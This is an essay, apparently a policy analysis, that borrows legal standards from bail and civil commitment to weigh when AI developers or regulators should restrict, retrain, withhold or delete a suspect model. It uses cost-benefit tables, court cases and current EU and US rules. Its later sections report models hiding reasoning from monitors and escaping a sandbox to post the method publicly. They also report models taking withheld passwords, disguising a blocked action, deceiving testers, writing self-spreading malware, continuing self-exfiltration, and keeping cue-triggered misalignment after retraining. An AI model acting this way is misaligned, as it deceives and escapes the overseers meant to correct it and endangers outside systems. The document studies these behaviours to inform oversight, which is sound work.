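| Measure | Cost | Harm averted | Risk threshold | Net value at 1% risk | Net value at 3% risk | Net value at 50% risk |
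| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict the model's tools | 2 | 50% | 0.4% | 3 | 13 | 248 |
| Delay the release | 10 | 80% | 1.25% | −2 | 14 | 390 |
| Retire the model | 100 | 100% | 10% | −90 | −70 | 400 |

At a 3% risk, the expected harm is 30 units. Restricting the model's tools prevents 15 of them but loses 2 units of value, for a net gain of 13. Delay prevents 24 and loses 10, for a net gain of 14, which makes it the best of the three options. Retirement prevents all 30 but loses 100, so it would do more harm than good.

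Once the risk passes a measure's threshold, that measure is better than doing nothing, but another measure may be better still. Delay costs 8 more than restricting tools and averts another 30% of the harm, or 300, so it is the better choice only when the risk is above 8 ÷ 300, or about 2.7%. Retirement costs 90 more than delay and averts only another 20%, or 200, so it is the better choice only when the risk is above 45%. A developer that retired the model as soon as the risk passed 10% would spend the extra 90 to avert about 20 more in expected harm than delay would.

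Delay is only slightly better than restriction. If the loss from delay were 12 instead of 10, restriction would be better. The case against retirement is much more robust, because at a 3% risk the harm would have to be 15 times larger for retirement to be better than delay.

Errors in the forecast can also change which measure is best. OpenAI's forecasts of how often its models would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst was off by a factor of 21. If the true risk were 2% instead of 3%, restriction would be the best measure. If the 3% forecast were 21 times too high, the true risk would be 0.14%, and the developer should do nothing. If it were 21 times too low, the true risk would be 63%, and the developer should retire the model. A single large harm is probably harder to forecast than the common faults OpenAI was forecasting.

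### When the harm is enormous or the probability unknown

The formula gives strange results when H is very large. If the harm were 10 billion units, a measure that cost 100 units and averted all of it would be worth taking at a risk of one in 100 million. By the rule of three, a developer would need 300 million clean trials to show that a single trial carried less risk than that. Anyone who could imagine a big enough disaster could stop any project without giving much reason to think the disaster would happen.

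One objection to acting on a tiny chance of enormous disaster is that the model also has some tiny chance of preventing one, perhaps by finding a flaw in a power grid before an attacker does, and a developer who counts one chance has to count the other. This is right when nobody has more reason to expect the disaster than the rescue, but it doesn't excuse a developer from considering a small risk that is supported by evidence. GPT-6 Astra's attacks in AISI's simulation are evidence of a particular danger, so they deserve more weight than speculation about what some model might do.

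Often the developer can't put a single number on the risk. Suppose experts place it anywhere between 0.1% and 20%, a range that includes all three thresholds in the example. The developer could average the estimates, but the result would depend on how much weight each expert was given. Another method is to work out how far each option could fall short of the one that would be best if the true risk were known. Doing nothing could fall short by 150 units, retirement by 99 and restriction by 52. Delay could fall short by only about 9, because it does little harm if the model is safe and helps a lot if it isn't. This method is sensitive to the ends of the range, but it explains why a moderate measure can be a good choice when the risk is uncertain.

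### Rivals

If a developer holds back a model, its customers may go to a competitor whose model is just as dangerous. This lowers e in the formula. If it halved the protection from delay, delay would avert 40% of the harm instead of 80%. The threshold for delay would double to 2.5%, and its net value at a 3% risk would fall from 14 to 2. If the competitor's model were more dangerous, e could even be negative.

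A developer may argue that if it holds back a model, its customers will switch to a rival's worse one. This is a legitimate consideration, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody holds anything back. It also depends on what customers would do. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which had done better on the two evaluations the company cited. A developer that makes this argument should say which model its customers would use instead and why that model is worse. The argument is also much weaker against restricting a few tools than against cancelling a release, because most customers would probably stay.

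### The value of waiting for evidence

The example so far uses a fixed risk estimate, but a developer can usually learn more before it decides. Suppose the risk is 3% and the developer can run the test described earlier, which flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If the test flags the model, the risk rises to about 36%, and delay is the best response. If it doesn't, the risk falls to about 0.3%, which is below every threshold, so the developer can release the model without any of the three measures.

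Without the test, the developer's best option is delay, which has an expected loss of 16 units: 10 from the delay itself and 6 from harm that still occurs. The test lowers the expected loss to about 9.2 units, so it is worth running if doing so adds less than about 6.8 units of loss. That limit is more than three times the loss caused by restrictions on the model's tools themselves. If dangerous models recognize the test and it catches only 30% of them, it lowers the expected loss by only about 1.2 units.

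This is a good argument for reversible measures, such as a short delay, while the developer collects evidence. It does not apply to deleting a model's weights or publishing them for anyone to download, because the developer can't undo either one, whatever later evidence shows. But waiting is useful only if someone uses the time to investigate.

### Who bears the costs

Judges, like psychiatrists, have a reason to err on the side of detention. Stevenson observes that a judge may face bad press, or even lose their job, if someone they released commits a serious crime.

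Developers mostly have the opposite incentives. A delay immediately costs a developer income, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If the developer in the example counted only a tenth of the harm, its thresholds would all be ten times higher: 4% for restricting tools, 12.5% for delay and 100% for retirement. At a 3% risk it would do nothing, and its calculation would still look reasonable. Anyone reading a company's cost-benefit analysis should therefore check whose losses it counts.

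### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

The main alternative to weighing drawbacks against benefits in this way is the precautionary principle, which comes mostly from environmental policy. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This moderate version is compatible with the formula, which doesn't require certainty either. A stronger version would forbid a risky activity until someone shows that it is safe.

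The problem with the stronger version is that caution can also be dangerous. Given AISI's results, the stronger version might well have kept GPT-6 Astra off the market. Customers would then have continued to use GPT-5.6 Sol, which was more likely to misbehave in OpenAI's tests. A developer can't use a rule based only on the new model's dangers to determine whether the old one is worse.

But cost-benefit analysis works best when losses are recoverable, so that good and bad outcomes even out over many decisions. After a disaster that nobody could recover from, there would be no later decisions to offset the loss. If a developer releases 100 models and each independently carries a 1% risk of such a disaster, the chance of at least one is about 63%, even though the thresholds in the example would not justify delaying any of them. A large enough H would lower the threshold for each release, but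 the decision would then depend on a guess about H, which nobody knows how to measure.

Wheeler describes a method for bail that avoids some of this difficulty. A city decides how much total crime by released defendants it will tolerate, then works out the risk threshold for detention that keeps crime below that limit. In his data on just under 3,000 defendants, a risk tool predicted 1,200 crimes if judges released everybody. Keeping that number to 200 would have meant detaining everyone with a risk above 36%, about 1,500 people. That is an alarming loss of liberty, and Wheeler notes that the tool greatly overestimated the number of crimes.

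A limit on total risk makes more sense for models than for people, because holding back a model does much less harm than jailing a person. For ordinary faults, a developer can weigh the expected harm against the benefits one release at a time. For disasters that can't be undone, it would do better to set the total risk it will accept and divide that among its releases. To keep the chance of disaster across 100 releases to 1%, it could accept a risk of only about one in 10,000 per release.

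## How strong must the evidence be, and who has to supply it?

The risk threshold is how likely the harm must be before a measure is justified, and the standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that the harm is that likely. A court can be quite sure that a man poses a 20% risk of violence, much as a gambler can be sure that a die has a one in six chance of landing on six. The court can also suspect, on little evidence, that he poses an 80% risk.

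People often confuse how strong the evidence must be with how likely the predicted harm must be, and the wording of the law adds to the confusion. The Bail Reform Act, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *Salerno*, requires clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would keep other people reasonably safe, but it doesn't specify how much risk is compatible with being "reasonably" safe. Two judges could both be certain that a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a violent crime and still disagree about whether to detain him.

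A decision-maker who only wanted to minimize expected harm would not need a separate standard of proof. Suppose delaying a model is worthwhile if the risk of a serious attack is above 10%, and the evidence makes it equally likely that the risk is 2% or 30%. The average is 16%, so this decision-maker would delay the model. But there is only a 50% chance that the risk is above 10%, so a court that required clear and convincing evidence of this would not approve the delay.

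A strict standard of proof therefore seems to count the harm of a false alarm twice, because the threshold already includes it. The best defense of a strict standard is that officials might not apply the formula honestly. An official who wants someone locked up can easily produce a frightening estimate, and a strict standard makes the official find evidence for it. Dishonest estimates are less of a concern when a developer is deciding about its own model, since caution costs the developer money. The developer can reasonably act on the average risk when it can undo the measure, and keep a stricter standard for steps it can't undo, like deleting the weights.

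### The three standards

American courts mostly use three standards of proof. The percentages below come from *United States v. Fatico* (1978), in which Judge Jack Weinstein reported what the judges of his federal court in New York told him each standard meant.

| Standard | Typical use | How sure the judges thought they had to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Lawsuits over money | Just over 50% |
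| Clear and convincing evidence | Fraud, commitment to a mental hospital, detention before trial | 60–75% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | 76–95% |

Some judges would not give figures, and those who did disagreed considerably. An 80% certainty of guilt would have met one judge's standard for a criminal conviction but fallen well below another's. Most set the threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt below the 91% that Blackstone's ratio implies.

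In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court admitted it had found no study of how juries apply all three standards, and guessed that people understand the middle one least. It still thought the choice of standard mattered, because the standard divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides and reflects how much society values what is at stake.

### *Addington v. Texas*

Frank Addington had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals for six years when police arrested him in December 1975 for threatening his mother. She asked a court to commit him indefinitely. At a six-day trial, the state presented evidence that he had serious delusions, had often threatened his parents and had been involved in several assaults in hospital. Addington conceded that he was mentally ill and disputed only the opinion of two psychiatrists that he was "probably dangerous". The judge told the jury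 to require "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", and the jury found against him. A Texas appeals court thought the state should have had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, but the state's highest court thought a preponderance of the evidence would have been enough.

The U.S. Supreme Court chose the middle standard, without dissent. It rejected the preponderance standard because it splits the risk of error about equally between the two sides, and a person wrongly committed loses far more than the state does when it wrongly lets someone go. The Court also observed that everyone behaves strangely at times, so under a weak standard a jury might commit someone over a few odd incidents.

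The Court had several reasons for not requiring the criminal standard. Commitment isn't punishment, doctors and relatives keep watching the patient and can get mistakes corrected, and someone who is seriously ill may gain little from being free without treatment. Its main worry was that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove danger beyond a reasonable doubt, and people who badly needed care would go without it.

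The Court's trust in later correction looks misplaced. New York had held the *Baxstrom* patients for an average of 14 years, yet most of them assaulted nobody after they were moved. The argument from uncertainty is even stranger, because it lowers the standard of proof when the evidence is poor. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and left experts and the legislature to deal with the unreliability of psychiatric opinion.

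Part of this difficulty goes away if the law separates how likely the harm must be from how certain the proof must be. Nobody could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Addington would attack someone, but a state with good records might prove to that standard that patients like him had at least a 20% chance of doing so. That would be enough if the law had set the threshold at 20%. The Court cites an article by John Monahan and David Wexler whose title, *A Definite Maybe*, describes such a finding. Because the law put no number on "dangerous", the Court treated uncertainty about the future as weakness in the evidence.

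The Court's reasoning supports a low standard of proof for acting against a model. A false alarm mostly causes financial loss and inconvenience, and courts settle disputes over money by a preponderance of the evidence. A regulator who thinks a model is too dangerous to release should therefore not have to meet a higher standard. Even a preponderance may be too much to require when the possible harm is far greater than the loss from delay, as in the example above, where an even chance was enough.

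### Deciding on group statistics

Some evidence seems too thin for a verdict even when it meets the required probability. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organizers sue one spectator, chosen at random, and have no other evidence against him. There is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay, which meets the preponderance standard, but hardly anyone thinks he should lose. If that evidence were enough, the organizers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

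David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed an explanation in 2012. The evidence against this spectator would be the same whether or not he had paid, whereas a witness who says she saw him climb the fence would probably not have said so if he had come in through the gate. They add that verdicts of this kind give people no reason to obey the law, because the organizers can win against a spectator even if he pays.

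Risk scores for people share this weakness. A young man with two earlier convictions gets the same score whether he is planning a robbery or has decided to stop offending. But the objection is stronger against verdicts than against forecasts. Group figures can't establish that he committed a crime, as a verdict requires, but they are the right evidence for a forecast, which is only a claim that people like him reoffend 20% of the time. It is a mistake to treat the forecast as a finding about what he has decided.

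The objection mostly doesn't apply to a model, because testers can run that same model thousands of times. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 60 of AISI's 499 runs. That result came from its own weights, and a model without the tendency would have produced a different one. If the true rate in that set-up were 5% and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing 60 or more attacks would be less than one in 100 million. That proves a rate above 5% by any court's standard. It is still doubtful whether customers' work resembles the exercise.

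The objection does apply when someone judges a model by others like it, such as those that took as much computing power to train. It also applies to single incidents. If somebody breaks into a company's servers while GPT-6 Astra is working there, a 12% attack rate in a simulation doesn't show that the model did it, so an investigator would need the logs. A clean result on a test that the model recognizes also has the fault that Enoch and his colleagues describe, because a dangerous model could have produced the same result.

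### Who carries the burden

The evidence is often too weak to show either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe, and the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, METR thought the risk was probably low but found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Neither side could meet the burden of proof on that evidence, so Anthropic could carry on if critics had to prove the models dangerous, but would have to stop if it had to rule out misalignment itself.

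In preventive detention, the state normally has to prove that someone is dangerous. Under American drug law, by contrast, a manufacturer has to supply adequate evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already used in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more. She didn't have to show that the drug was harmful, and at first she couldn't have. In 1961, doctors abroad connected it with severe birth defects.

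The main argument for putting the burden of proof on AI developers is that they have the evidence. Outsiders can't run an unreleased model or search the records of its work inside the company unless the company lets them. A developer without that burden also has little reason to run tests that might embarrass it.

The main argument against requiring developers to prove a model safe is that proof may be impossible. No practical number of clean trials can rule out a very rare fault, and a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, which can't happen with a drug. Strict licensing also does harm that few people notice, such as when patients die waiting for a good drug to be approved.

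These are good objections to demanding certainty, but not to requiring the developer to supply the evidence, because how strong the evidence must be is a separate choice. The developer could be required to show only that the risk is more likely than not below the threshold.

### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden on the developer without prescribing a fixed list of tests. Britain required them from operators of offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For an agent like GPT-6 Astra, one might go as follows:

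1. The developer makes a claim precise enough to be wrong, such as that agents working for customers will damage outside systems less than once a year.
2. It lists the ways the claim could fail. An agent might attack on its own initiative, for example, or a criminal might trick it into attacking.
3. For each of these, it argues that the model can't do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model wouldn't try.
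4. It supports each argument with evidence, such as hacking tests, trials of the filters or replays of real tasks.
5. A reviewer looks for gaps, and the developer specifies which changes to the product would require a new case.

The three arguments in step 3 come from a 2024 paper on safety cases for AI by Joshua Clymer and colleagues. They add a fourth for very advanced systems, which is that AI advisers with a good record judge the system safe. METR relied mostly on the argument from inability when it judged Anthropic's models, but that argument will stop holding as models improve.

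The weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them want a particular answer. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The plane had a safety case, but the official review found that those who prepared it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. This problem is probably worse with AI, where one company writes the case, holds the evidence and often decides who may review it. A reviewer whose job is to argue that the model is dangerous would help, as long as the company can't choose or dismiss them.

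### Shifting the burden after an alarm

One compromise is to let developers release models by default, but shift the burden of proof to them once an evaluation raises a specific alarm. *Jones v. United States* (1983) provides a rough parallel. Michael Jones had tried to steal a jacket, and a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to commit him indefinitely on only a preponderance of the evidence. It reasoned that the verdict had established beyond a reasonable doubt that he had committed a criminal act, which indicated he was dangerous. He was entitled to a hearing within 50 days, where he had to prove that he was no longer ill or no longer dangerous.

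The compromise suits models well because it is much easier to check whether a model still behaves in a particular way than whether it is safe. AISI's 60 attacks would clearly have counted as an alarm, and OpenAI would then have had to show that GPT-6 Astra wouldn't do the same for customers. The most obvious way to show this would have been to repeat the exercise with the filters switched on.

*Jones* also illustrates the danger that a trivial event can shift the burden. Trying to steal a jacket is poor evidence that a man will be violent, just as one odd answer in a test is poor evidence that a model will attack anyone. The alarm has to concern the harm that people fear. The compromise would also give developers a reason not to look for alarms, so outsiders would have to choose at least some of the tests. And it doesn't help with a model that hides its misbehavior well enough to raise no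 alarm. For models that could cause a disaster, requiring a full safety case from the start would be safer.

### What current rules require

As of early December 2026, the EU, California and New York do not require developers to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before they release it. In the EU, the main provision is *Article 93* of the AI Act. Its official text as of 27 July 2026 marks no amendments. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds an urgent procedure. California has *Senate Bill 53* (2025), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like other large developers, also have their own frameworks, cited here in their 2025 versions.

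| Rule | Who has to show what | To whom | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, mitigation measures | The Commission, that its evaluation points to a systemic risk | The developer, and EU courts if it sues | "Serious and substantiated concern" |
| EU, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission, that the measure is needed | The developer, and EU courts if it sues | "Necessary and appropriate" |
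| EU, urgent interim measures | The Commission, that the developer broke the AI Act and serious damage may follow | The developer, and EU courts if it sues | A "prima facie" finding |
| California | The developer, what risks it found and how it manages them | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | None; the developer sets its own risk thresholds |
| New York | The developer, how it sets risk thresholds | The public, with state officials as enforcers | The developer sets its own risk thresholds |
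| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff, that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | The company's leaders | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Staff, that they have reduced the risk to a manageable level | An internal review | None |

The EU's most demanding wording applies to mitigation, a milder step than a recall. The Commission, the EU's executive, needs serious and substantiated concern before it can request mitigation, but a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would probably still expect stronger evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. Article 93 uses the word "requests", but a company that ignores one risks a fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

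A prima facie finding holds unless somebody rebuts it, so the Commission can block a model quickly on fairly little evidence. However, the finding must be that the developer broke the law, not merely that the model is dangerous. A very dangerous model would still suggest a breach, because the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The Commission has apparently not used Article 93 against anyone yet. Its powers took effect on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September its spokesman mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after models from both companies broke into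 outside organizations during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether these powers cover a model that its developer is still testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's view that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as placing something on the market. The urgent procedure expressly lets the Commission keep a model off the market, which supports action before a release but gives weaker support for action against a company that only uses the model in-house.

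Meeting the burden of proof also requires access and staff. On paper, the Commission can demand access to everything the developer's own employees can use, including the weights, and can make the developer switch off any logging of the Commission's tests. But Christoph describes the responsible unit as small and cites a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 people by 2030. Until then, the Commission will depend heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter that criticizes how the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The criticism seems fair, since according to Soares, OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May.

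California's law requires disclosure rather than proof. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each release. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster (2025) notes, but nobody can use the law to stop a model. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

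The California law requires little of developers when evaluations turn up warning signs. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but not when it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior. They must publish risk assessments only when they release a model, so a company that cancels one, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, doesn't have to publish what it found. It must still send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

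New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Davis Polk, a law firm, writes that developers will have to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and that the Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, add that the office can make rules. Those rules might eventually clarify what evidence developers need.

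For now, American developers mostly set their own standard of evidence. Anthropic set itself a demanding one in May 2025, when it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but it couldn't rule that out. Drug licensing similarly makes the applicant show that a product is safe, but a regulator judges the evidence, whereas Anthropic judged its own. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes their commitments more credible. The requirement also gives developers a reason to keep those commitments vague, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently".

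## Should a suspect model be restricted, retrained, withheld or shut down?

A developer that decides to act on a forecast still has to choose a measure. It has more options than a court, which can detain a defendant, release him on conditions or let him go, and it can combine several. The table lists seven options, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Loss if the model is safe after all | Danger left if it isn't | Can the developer undo it? |
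| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closer monitoring | Computing costs, less privacy, some interrupted tasks | Whatever the monitor misses or catches too late | Yes, at once |
| Fewer tools or permissions | The model does less useful work | Harm through the remaining tools, or a way around the limits | Yes, at once |
| Release to selected users | Everyone else waits | Misbehavior while working for honest users | Yes |
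| Retraining | Computing time, perhaps some useful abilities | A fault that no longer shows up in tests | Yes, if the old weights still exist |
| No public release | Customers go without, and the developer loses income | Misbehavior inside the company | Yes |
| An end to internal use | Slower research, including research on the fault | Theft of the weights, and flaws in work the model has already done | Yes |
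| Deletion | The model, and the chance to find out whether the forecast was right | Copies elsewhere | No |

The best choice depends on where the danger comes from. If the worry is that criminals will use the model, controlling who gets access makes sense. That helps much less if the worry is misalignment, because a misaligned model can do damage even when honest people use it.

### Monitoring and permissions

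A monitor is usually another language model that reads an agent's actions, and often its chain of thought, and flags anything suspicious. Checking each action before it takes effect slows the agent down, while checking afterwards avoids this delay but can't prevent the first incident.

Monitoring works well against a careless model, which makes no effort to hide what it does, but less well against a deceptive one. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, according to Transformer. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, that an early version was better than its predecessor at completing covert side tasks without a monitor flagging them.

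Limits on a model's permissions don't depend on judging the model correctly, because the software around it enforces them. That software can withhold passwords, block network connections, or confine the model to a sandbox, a sealed-off computer. Even a badly aligned agent can't attack anyone over the internet if it has no way to connect.

But restrictions work only if the model can't get around them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user told an earlier version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox that could reach only a few services. The model gained broad internet access and sent the researcher a message, as asked. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Earlier versions also searched the computer's memory and obtained passwords that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. Once, when a safeguard blocked the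 model from starting a program with extra privileges, it disguised the attempt and tried again, but another safeguard stopped it.

These examples are a reason to use several limits at once. They also suggest that a sandbox gets less reliable as models get better at hacking, so a developer should test the sandbox against the model it is meant to hold.

### Release to selected users

In a restricted release, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and accepts requests only from approved accounts. Anthropic chose this for Mythos Preview after the model, in testing, found unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Anthropic gave a few partners access to the model for cyber defense.

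Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its abilities, not because it considered the model misaligned. The skills that help a defender find flaws would also help an attacker. Anthropic described the final version as exceptionally well aligned in its average behavior. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for previous models, and noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework, did not require the restriction. Mythos Preview is therefore a poor precedent for acting on predicted misalignment. The restriction is more like a rule that only licensed firms may buy explosives. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the restriction with OpenAI's phased release of GPT-6 Astra.

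Releasing a model only to selected users has one advantage against misalignment, because a developer can ask a few partners to take precautions that millions of customers would ignore. Anthropic urged its partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse.

### Retraining, and the case of Claude Opus 4

Retraining has no close equivalent in detention. A court can order therapy, but it can't adjust a person's brain until they pass a test. A developer can do roughly that with a model by training it further, on examples of good behavior or by reinforcement learning. Usually nobody can tell which weights produce the fault, so the developer has to judge the repair by testing the model again.

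Developers turn to retraining readily partly because it does little harm if the forecast was wrong. It wastes some computing time and may make the model a little less useful. If the model really would have misbehaved, the result depends on whether retraining fixed the problem.

In 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models, Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. The model sometimes kept up a deception when questioned, and in some runs it tried to write self-spreading malware or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised against deploying this version "either internally or externally".

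Anthropic had seen much the same behavior in its own tests and attributed most of it to the early version following harmful instructions too readily. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none gave it an ordinary instruction to be helpful and honest. Anthropic worked on the model's excessive compliance and released the final version in May 2025.

The version Anthropic released was not the one Apollo had tested, so Anthropic didn't exactly overrule Apollo. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It relied on similar scenarios of its own, in which the model seemed to behave about as well as others already in use. Anthropic may well have been right to release it, and Apollo thought even the early version wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Still, releasing the model without repeating the tests is hard to defend. The tests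 already existed, and although a pass would have proved little, another failure would have been strong evidence that the repair hadn't worked.

Another of Anthropic's repairs fell short. When testers made Claude Opus 4 believe it had already copied itself out of the company without permission, it generally continued the escape. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this. Anthropic added targeted training very late, and the behavior was still largely present in the final model.

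### Repairs that hide the fault

When a repair visibly fails, the developer at least knows that the problem remains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied repairs that seem to succeed. They started from an effect called emergent misalignment. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, may also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

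The researchers produced this effect on purpose, mostly in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two models that are now old. They tried three fixes:

- They mixed the bad examples with good ones.
- They trained the model on good examples afterwards.
- They changed the instructions in the training data to make the bad behavior look acceptable.

To measure the result, the researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times. Then they asked again with a cue that resembled the bad training data. One model had been trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, so its cue was a mention of fish or the sea. For most models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python code.

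| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three of the questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | Close to 0% | 0.41% |
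| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Close to 0% | 7.1% |

A developer whose finished model had failed a test would train it on good answers afterwards, and this method produced the least alarming result. In an earlier study of GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, cues of this kind raised the share of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. By that rough comparison, training on 10,000 good answers removed nearly all of the problem. A developer who asked only the ordinary questions, without the cue, would have seen almost no sign of what remained. But at a rate of 0.41%, a million prompts with the cue would still produce about 4,100 misaligned answers.

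The results for mixed data are more worrying, but they concern how a fault gets into a model, not how to repair it. Companies train on data from many sources, and a few bad examples can slip in. The researchers found misalignment triggered by a cue even when insecure code made up only 5% of the training data.

Their explanation is that a model can fit bad examples either by becoming worse in general or by learning to behave badly in situations that resemble the examples. Good chat answers correct the first tendency, but they contain no code templates, so they do little to break the connection between code templates and bad behavior.

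The cues can be hard to guess. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless ones. When asked its name in the same format as the 90 answers, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then used a technique called inoculation prompting. They trained the model again with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which gave it an innocent reason for the odd answers. The model then hardly ever claimed to be Hitler unless the instruction appeared again, in which case it nearly always did. Some versions also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction that someone checking the repair would be unlikely to try.

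Training methods closer to those that companies use seem to leave less misaligned behavior. In another experiment with inoculation prompting, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the cue was present after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate, but none of these changes reduced it to zero.

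Dubiński and colleagues used small training runs on deliberately bad data, and did not test reinforcement learning. The best evidence that the problem also arises in realistic training comes from a 2025 study they cite, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Models in that study had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat-like prompts brought their misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but on some tests of agents up to 70% of it remained. A developer who looked only at the chats would have released the model. (The same study found that inoculation prompting reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%, so it was far from useless.)

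### How robust these effects are

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust emergent misalignment is. They trained one open model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

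If something as trivial as answer length can change the result this much, the exact percentages in the table above deserve little trust. But the finding shouldn't reassure a developer that relies on retraining, because the improvement from retraining was as fragile as the original fault. Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment and say their results don't imply it is absent. They also didn't compare the model's answers with and without a cue from the training data, so they have no evidence either way about faults that appear only with a cue.

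A developer should therefore retest a repaired model in situations like the one where it failed, using tests that were not part of the retraining. If GPT-6 Astra had been retrained after AISI's exercise, a general questionnaire would have been nearly worthless as a retest, and more hacking exercises with reworded instructions would have been much better. It also makes sense to keep the monitoring and permission limits for a while after retraining, since millions of real requests may well include a cue that no tester thought of.

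### Why withholding a model isn't enough

Withholding a model from release doesn't change the model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". That decision protected customers, but not people the model could affect from inside the company.

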